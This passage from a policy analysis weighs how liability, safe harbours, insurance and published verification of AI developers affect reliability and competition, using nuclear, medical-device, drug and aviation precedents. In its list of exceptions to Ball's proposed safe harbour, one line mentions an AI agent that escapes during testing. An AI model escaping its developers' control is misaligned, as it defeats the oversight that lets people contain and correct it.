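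So the knowledge that could have prevented the accident existed 18 months earlier but had not reached the people who needed it. A presidential commission recommended that the industry study its operating experience systematically. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this and to set standards.

INPO shares knowledge in two main ways. It collects reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes, identifies those that matter to other plants, and sends out the lessons with recommended changes. It also sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who give advice and bring ideas back to their own plants. An engineer from a rival AI developer would learn much less from reading a redacted audit than from spending two weeks inside the audited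 developer's offices.

Each inspection produces a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, explains that the companies keep these ratings from the public because plant staff speak more openly to inspectors if their admissions will not appear in newspapers or help opponents in court. But the chief executives learn one another's ratings at private meetings, where a bad one is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account, so poor performance costs money.

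The companies also cooperated because, after Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Each therefore had a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, which is what Rees's title refers to.

#### Did the plants become more reliable?

A common measure of reliability is how often a reactor shuts down automatically because something has gone wrong. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven of these shutdowns a year in the early 1980s. By 2010 a typical plant had none. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied the plants' operating histories and found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island.

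It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear company joined, so there is no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Owners already had a strong reason to prevent shutdowns, because an idle reactor can cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Ellis also had an interest in presenting INPO as a success.

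INPO's ratings were confidential, but the regulator published reports of incidents at nuclear plants and, for many years, its own assessments of how well companies ran the plants. The ratings therefore added private pressure to an industry that already faced considerable public scrutiny.

Private pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. The public, including the plant's neighbours, did not know about INPO's earlier warnings and so could not have acted on them.

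Even so, the case is good evidence that detailed knowledge of failures can spread through an industry without publication. It may have spread further than publication would have allowed, since companies might have told INPO less if outsiders could read the reports. (Legal protection for such reports raises separate questions about victims' ability to sue.)

#### Why AI developers might share less

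Nuclear companies lost no customers by helping one another, because most had a local monopoly on electricity. AI developers compete for the same customers, so similar cooperation would probably work best for methods of preventing disasters, since a disaster could bring strict regulation on all of them.

A private arrangement can also increase concentration if it leaves small companies out. In the earlier example with ten large developers, each spends $9 million a year on reliability and pays 1.9 cents a task in total. If they pool their research privately and keep the same failure rate, each pays about 1.1 cents. A small developer outside the group still pays 10 cents, so its disadvantage grows from 8.1 to 8.9 cents a task. INPO avoided this by including every American company that ran a nuclear plant, but hardly any new companies were trying to enter that industry.

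An AI version would need to admit small developers on terms they could afford. It would also have to decide whether to admit deployers, who see many of the everyday failures, and foreign developers, whom some governments may want to exclude.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a high-risk medical device is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. If the device is a new type, neither the company nor the FDA may know at first which tests would be convincing. Once they work this out, the next company with a similar device can benefit.

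Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than later applicants. This implies average waits of about 28 months for the first company and 21 months for later ones. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing the device to market.

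The delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what the FDA wanted. Approval times were only weakly related to how novel the technology was, but they fell meaningfully after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that companies with less money have more trouble with a long, uncertain wait.

This is the best evidence among these cases that published knowledge about testing can make entry cheaper. It supports publishing the test method as well as the pass or fail result. A start-up with an AI agent that moves money would save time if a verifier had published the tests it requires for such agents and the results it accepts.

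Guidelines may not be the cause of faster approval, because the FDA may write them once it understands a type of device well enough to approve it quickly anyway. Faster approval also helps large followers as well as small ones, and Stern did not measure changes in market shares. Each company would also prefer a rival to spend the extra seven months teaching the FDA how to assess a new device. A government could share this burden by helping to pay for the first assessment of a new kind of AI product and publishing the method.

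### Drug regulation and small firms

Stricter testing can harm small companies even if publication later makes testing easier. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Trials became longer and more expensive.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that FDA regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. Larger companies' productivity fell only moderately, and the sales they gained from reduced competition with smaller companies more than made up for the loss. The regulation seems to have increased large companies' share of the market, as one would expect when a fixed cost rises.

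The main doubt is whether regulation caused the whole difference. Drug research was changing in other ways at the time, and small companies might have found it harder to keep up anyway. Thomas also studied compulsory testing and approval, which goes further than the AI audit laws. Those laws require audits but do not make developers wait for a regulator's permission to sell each product.

The findings of Thomas and Stern are compatible, because testing requirements can put small companies at a disadvantage while published guidelines remove part of it. In the earlier example, a $1 million annual audit costs the small developer 10 cents a task and the large one 0.1 cents. If published guidelines cut the cost of the audit by a quarter, the small developer would save 2.5 cents a task but still pay over 7 cents a task more than the large one. Guidelines help small companies most when the requirement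 would exist anyway, and they are a poor reason to introduce an expensive one.

#### Letting later companies rely on earlier tests

In the United States, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let a company that copied an existing drug rely on the original maker's trials if it showed that its copy worked in the same way in the body. The Congressional Budget Office (1998) reported that generics' share of prescription drugs, measured in pills and other units sold, rose from 19 per cent in 1984 to 43 per cent in 1996.

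The law accounts for only part of the increase, because insurers and state governments were also encouraging pharmacists to use generic drugs. But the cost of repeating the trials had clearly been an obstacle. Later companies also benefited from the original maker's data without the FDA having to publish it.

An AI verifier could do something similar. Suppose 500 small companies build booking assistants on the same open-weight model. The verifier could test the model once, accept that result for all of them and examine only what each company had changed. This wouldn't teach the companies how to make a better model, but each would pay much less to prove that its product was safe.

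### Does any study trace the whole chain?

None of these studies traces the whole sequence in which a rule leads to publication, the shared knowledge makes it easier for new firms to enter, and market concentration falls. The table shows what researchers measured in each case.

| Case | Reliability or safety | Whether other firms learned | Entry or exit | Market shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Yes, disputed for illness | No | Rough check for closures | No |
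| Chicken slaughterhouses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software flaws | Speed of repair | Only indirectly | No | No |
| Heart surgery report cards | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes, without a comparison group | Yes, but mostly in private | No | No |
| Medical devices | No | Only through faster approval | Yes | No |
| Drug regulation | No | No | Research by small firms | Sales gains by large firms |

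The effect of publication on quality is the best measured of these links but matters least for concentration. Restaurants could respond to a bad grade by cleaning their kitchens, which requires no secret knowledge. A small AI developer with a bad score might want to improve just as much but not know how. The best evidence of firms learning from one another comes from nuclear power, which had almost no new entrants to benefit. Combining these findings would also assume that each link works in AI as it did in a different industry.

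The spread of knowledge is difficult to study because it can bias the comparison researchers usually make to measure a rule's effect, between companies that the rule covers and companies that it does not. The Illinois audits, for example, will cover only large developers, so a researcher might compare developers just above and just below the threshold. But if the smaller developers learn from the published audits, both groups will improve, and the audits will seem to have achieved little.

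Researchers could avoid this by following particular faults instead of whole companies. Suppose a verifier tested 40 developers' models for 20 faults and published its findings and repairs for ten of the faults, chosen at random, a year before the rest. If knowledge spreads, the developers would fix those ten faster than the others. Researchers could then check whether small developers gained the most and whether they won customers as a result. Delaying publication would leave some faults unrepaired for longer, so the verifier would have to choose faults that were unlikely to cause serious harm.

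## How liability and public verification affect each other

A verifier's report that helps rivals prevent a failure can also help victims prove that the developer was careless. Liability can therefore reduce what developers are willing to publish.

Suppose a developer discovers and repairs a fault that made its coding agent mishandle very long instructions, and that has already caused shoppers $2 million of harm. If the developer says nothing, few shoppers will connect a stolen card number with the agent, so the developer expects to pay 10 per cent of the harm, or $200,000. If it publishes a description of the fault, lawyers will know whom to sue and what went wrong, so it expects to pay half, or $1 million. Publishing would therefore cost the developer an extra $800,000, even if it would save rivals much more.

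### Why lawsuits discourage disclosure

Companies that suffer cyberattacks already behave this way. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers lead the response to an attack partly because their involvement is expected to keep the findings confidential. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that lawyers also limit and shape what staff and consultants write down afterwards.

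Some lawyers intervene before anything has gone wrong. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that lawyers told researchers they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, such as reports with red warning labels. An AI developer that followed such lawyers' advice might avoid commissioning a test it expected to fail.

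Courts sometimes make companies disclose such reports. Alston & Bird (2021) describes a case in which a court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over a consultant's report on a cyberattack, even though outside lawyers had directed the consultant. The court found that Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. Rulings like this help victims but also give other companies a reason to put less in writing.

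Woods told The Stack that this extreme caution is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over data breaches matter less. That supports the idea that lawsuits cause the secrecy, but it is one researcher's observation, not a measured comparison.

Liability can also make companies disclose more. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in their securities filings. The filings covered half of the matched incidents, and the results suggest that companies eventually disclose a harm only where someone can hold them to account for it. But a warning to investors that AI might malfunction contains nothing a rival's engineers can use. Liability may therefore lead companies to publish more general warnings and fewer useful technical reports, apart from those that lawsuits force them to release.

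### How aviation protects safety reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes in the United States and reports on their probable cause. Since 1958, federal law has barred anyone from using any part of the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Other manufacturers can read why a part failed, but victims cannot show the report to a jury. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court threw out a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

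Victims can still use the facts investigators find. The NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) explains that the ban does not cover investigators' factual reports, and that investigators can give sworn evidence about what they found but not their opinions. The rule is a useful model, but Congress mainly wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits and stop it from having too much influence on them, so the rule's history does not prove that legal protection makes companies more open.

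The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also has a confidential reporting programme for pilots, mechanics and others. They send their reports to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes what it learns. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the regulator will not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it still imposes no fine or suspension on a person who filed a report, provided that:

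- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not suggest that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached.

A separate programme for companies offers a closer comparison to AI developers. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), a company that reports its own accidental violation receives a letter of correction instead of a fine. The company must stop the violation at once and report it immediately, before the FAA learns of it elsewhere. It must also agree to a lasting fix, including a later check that the fix worked. The violation must not cast doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate.

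| Aviation rule | Protection | What it excludes | What other companies can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using NTSB reports in court | Victims cannot use the Board's conclusions in damages suits | The facts that investigators found | The probable cause of the accident |
| Confidential reports to NASA | Anonymity, and no fine or suspension | Accidents and crimes, and penalties for deliberate violations | Anonymous lessons |
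| Voluntary disclosure by companies | A letter instead of a fine | Deliberate violations and those the FAA already knew about | Little, because the FAA protects the records from public release |

Both FAA programmes limit the regulator's penalties, and neither promises protection from victims' lawsuits.

#### Could the same rules work for AI?

A law could require AI verifiers to publish their reports but bar the reports' conclusions as evidence in damages suits, while still letting victims use the test results and system records. Victims would then need their own experts to argue that the developer was careless, so some would lose cases they would otherwise have won.

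Suppose this protection reduced the share of harm that the developer in the one-developer example pays from 10 to 8 per cent. The developer would cut its reliability spending from about $2.2 million to $1.8 million, and annual harm would rise by almost $4 million. The protection would be worthwhile only if the extra published findings prevented more harm than that. The increase in harm would probably be smaller under strict liability, because victims would not have to prove carelessness.

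Anonymity would protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot, because a report about a failure that affected hundreds of millions of users could be about only a few companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends standard categories broad enough for each to contain many reports, and accepts the loss of detail. But engineers need that detail to find the same fault in their own systems.

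*Beyond Predictable Paths* also cites European aviation law, which combines compulsory reporting with anonymity and a policy of not punishing people who report. It suggests a similar approach for the serious incidents that companies must report under the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants also thought that legal protection could encourage companies to report risks early. They suggested sharing general findings widely and reserving the most sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

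People who test AI systems may need protection too, since a developer could sue them or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting testers who act in good faith, disclose faults responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a new law.

### How test results can make liability work better

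Published test results could help courts set the standard of care under negligence. In the one-developer example, a court might require only the $4 million that most developers spend. If results showed that developers who spent $9 million had half as many failures, the court could see that the extra $5 million would have prevented $10 million of harm.

Careful developers benefit as well. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a state report about AI, points out that a company can already use its compliance with good practices as evidence of reasonable care. Weil and Arnold also argue that better information helps companies divide liability by contract. A bank that knows how often a coding agent fails can judge whether to accept the developer's cap on damages or pay more for a higher one.

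Liability, in turn, gives developers a reason to act on the results of public verification. Weil and Arnold compare AI with climate change, where decades of clear evidence have not been enough to make fossil fuel companies bear the cost of their emissions. Publishing the risk to shoppers' card numbers would likewise change little on its own.

#### Cheaper insurance for reliable developers

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI changes too quickly for this to work well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers use test scores to set premiums and use audit reports to assess customers faster. Insurers have paid for testing before, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity.

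Many insurers currently seem to know little about how their customers manage AI. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, though the two surveys may cover different kinds of company.

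A small, reliable developer has the most to gain from better information. Suppose half of all small developers have systems that fail once in 10,000 tasks, and the other half have systems that fail once in 100,000. Each developer sells 10 million tasks a year, each failure causes $1,000 of harm, and the developers are fully liable. Expected claims are then $1 million a year for a less reliable developer and $100,000 for a more reliable one.

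An insurer that cannot tell reliable developers from less reliable ones charges everyone the average of $550,000, or 5.5 cents a task. The reliable developers may then choose not to buy insurance, which would push the premium for the others towards $1 million. If a trusted test cost a reliable developer $300,000 and cut its premium to $100,000, it would pay $400,000 in total and save 1.5 cents a task. A free public test would save it 4.5 cents a task.

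Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a similar result in a model of professional firms that use AI and promise to pay for mistakes. When an insurer charges the whole profession one price, competent firms subsidise incompetent ones. Audits remove this subsidy. Without audits, more insurance does not widen the range of jobs in which a firm's promise shows that it is competent.

Bauer also shows why insurers may do too little auditing. An audit helps clients choose between firms, but the insurer earns nothing from that benefit. The model covers professional firms, but the same problem could arise with AI developers, which would be a reason to pay for some of the tests with public money.

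Test results would not make every AI risk insurable. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of deployments rely on three companies' models, and they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at those companies. The dentists' booking company could therefore score extremely well on tests and still have no cover if the model it uses fails.

Claims can also provide information about how to improve reliability. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice. They say that this helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to obtain. For AI, they propose a shared database of incidents and detailed technical reports as a condition of settling major claims. Many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers, which would benefit from a larger market for AI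 insurance.

All of this depends on liability. Weil and Arnold point out that developers who do not expect to pay for harm have no reason to insure against it. Even if the law required them to buy insurance, premiums would not reflect the harm their systems cause.

### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour can combine liability and verification by protecting developers from liability only if they are certified. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private certifiers. Developers who chose to join one would have to meet its safety standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, victims could not sue them for harm caused by users who misuse their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind independent verification organizations.

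Ball argues that society does not hold a telephone company responsible when a customer uses its network for fraud, and that AI will become a similarly basic technology. The safe harbour has several exceptions:

- It would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- It would not cover other laws, such as those on consumer protection.
- It would not cover the developer's own use of its models, such as an agent that escapes during testing.

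Shoppers in the checkout case could probably still sue, because the shop used the coding agent as intended and the agent made the mistake. Ball's proposal therefore leaves liability for most reliability failures in place. A safe harbour that also covered those failures would affect reliability spending much more.

#### What the developer gains

Suppose misuse costs each developer in the two-firm example 1 cent a task in expected damages, and certification costs $1 million a year, including the safeguards it requires. The large developer would get certified because doing so saves it $10 million in damages. If courts rarely made developers pay for misuse and the large developer's expected damages were only $500,000, it wouldn't get certified unless customers valued the certificate. Ball expects the certificate to help developers win corporate customers, especially in regulated industries.

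The small developer faces only $100,000 in expected damages, so it doesn't join. The large developer's cost of misuse falls from 1 cent to 0.1 cents a task, while the small one still pays 1 cent. A voluntary safe harbour could therefore increase concentration. Ball suggests that some certifiers might specialise in start-ups, but in this example they would have to cut the cost of certification by more than 90 per cent.

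#### Will certifiers compete by being lenient?

Certifiers would compete for developers' business, which Ball hopes will keep costs down and encourage better ways of testing. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, which would also let developers choose their verifiers. King expects developers to avoid verifiers that charge more or have a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer that wants a fast, cheap assessment may also prefer a verifier that asks few difficult questions.

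Ball's main safeguard is that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection. This would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a lenient certifier, because the developer could lose its protection through another client's failure.

The threat of revocation may be too weak to make developers choose strict certifiers. Suppose meeting a strict certifier's requirements costs a large developer $5 million a year, and meeting a lenient one's costs $1 million. The lenient certifier saves the developer $4 million a year. If revocation would remove one year of protection, worth $10 million, the strict certifier is the better choice only if choosing the lenient one raises the annual chance of revocation by more than 40 percentage points. If revocation would remove three years of protection, the threshold falls to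 about 13 points.

The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that most of the industry used. Ball describes revocation as a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. A fine on the certifier or a public account of its mistakes would be easier to use for smaller failures. Ball also proposes regular government audits of certifiers and suggests limits on their financial and staff ties to AI companies.

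#### Does protection undermine certification?

Weil and Arnold object that a safe harbour would give companies much less reason to take precautions that the certifier did not require. Suppose a new monitoring tool would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of harm from misuse. A fully liable developer would buy it, but a certified developer would not until the certifier required it.

Protecting certified developers from liability can also reduce the information that makes certification useful. If victims cannot sue these developers for misuse, insurers will have fewer claims to learn from, and lawsuits will reveal fewer failures. Developers also value the safe harbour only because they would otherwise face liability, so they would have little reason to seek certification if a legislature protected every developer regardless.

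Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to set standards. Most cases end before trial, so they create no precedent, and juries can award very different amounts for similar harms. Because the scheme is voluntary, Ball presents it as a test of whether certification works better than liability. But only developers choose whether to join, even though their choice can take away victims' right to sue.

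As a compromise, Ball suggests limiting the safe harbour to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would preserve some of the incentive to exceed the standard, although Ball warns that fewer developers might join. Weil and Arnold would keep ordinary negligence law, in which good test results help a developer defend itself but do not guarantee that it wins.

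An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers in return for much less. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that developers could not be sued over catastrophic harm if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore qualify. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass.

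### Using insurance fees to fund shared research

Even a fully liable developer has too little reason to fund research that mostly helps its rivals. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using insurance fees to solve this problem. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and pay a fee for every training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

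The government would use some of this money to add to developers' own contributions to safety research. The method, called quadratic financing, gives a project more public money when more developers support it. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one developer gives $1 million, the project receives that $1 million and no public money. If four developers give $250,000 each, it receives $4 million, of which $3 million comes from the fees. Support from several developers suggests that the research would help the whole industry.

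The method works well in the earlier example of ten equal developers that share all their research. Each extra dollar a developer gives raises the project's funding by $10, which offsets the fact that it receives only a tenth of the benefit. The developers together contribute about $3.1 million and the fees add $27.5 million, the same total as under the 90 per cent subsidy.

This formula is easy to abuse. A developer that gave $1 million through four companies would also attract $3 million of public money. Trout therefore wants protection against fraud and collusion, and acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The fees would also have to reflect risk accurately. American nuclear operators paid fees based on their plants' maximum power, which gave them no reason to run the plants more safely.

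Trout and colleagues propose an industry research body similar to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Their plan concerns disasters, but insurers could also fund research on everyday failures.

### Liability with and without shared methods

The two-firm example shows how publication can change liability's effect on competition. The table gives each developer's cost per task, including reliability spending and damages.

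| | Large developer's methods stay private | Large developer's methods are public |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak liability (L = 0.25)** | Large: 0.9 cents; small: 2.5 cents | Large: 0.9 cents; small: 0.5 cents |
| **Full liability (L = 1)** | Large: 1.9 cents; small: 10 cents | Large: 1.9 cents; small: 1 cent |

The table holds the large developer's reliability spending at $4 million under weak liability and $9 million under full liability, although copying could lead that developer to spend less. It also assumes that the small developer can use the methods fully and at no cost. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

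Stronger liability increases the small developer's disadvantage if the methods stay private, but increases its advantage from 0.4 to 0.9 cents a task if they are public. Publishing the methods saves the small developer 9 cents a task when liability is strong, compared with 2 cents when it is weaker.

But full liability also gives the large developer more reason to keep its failures private. If a legislature introduced full liability and let developers decide whether to publish, the small developer could therefore end up paying 10 cents a task. Requiring publication while barring the use of verifiers' conclusions as evidence in court could bring that cost closer to 1 cent, but some victims would find it harder to win their cases.
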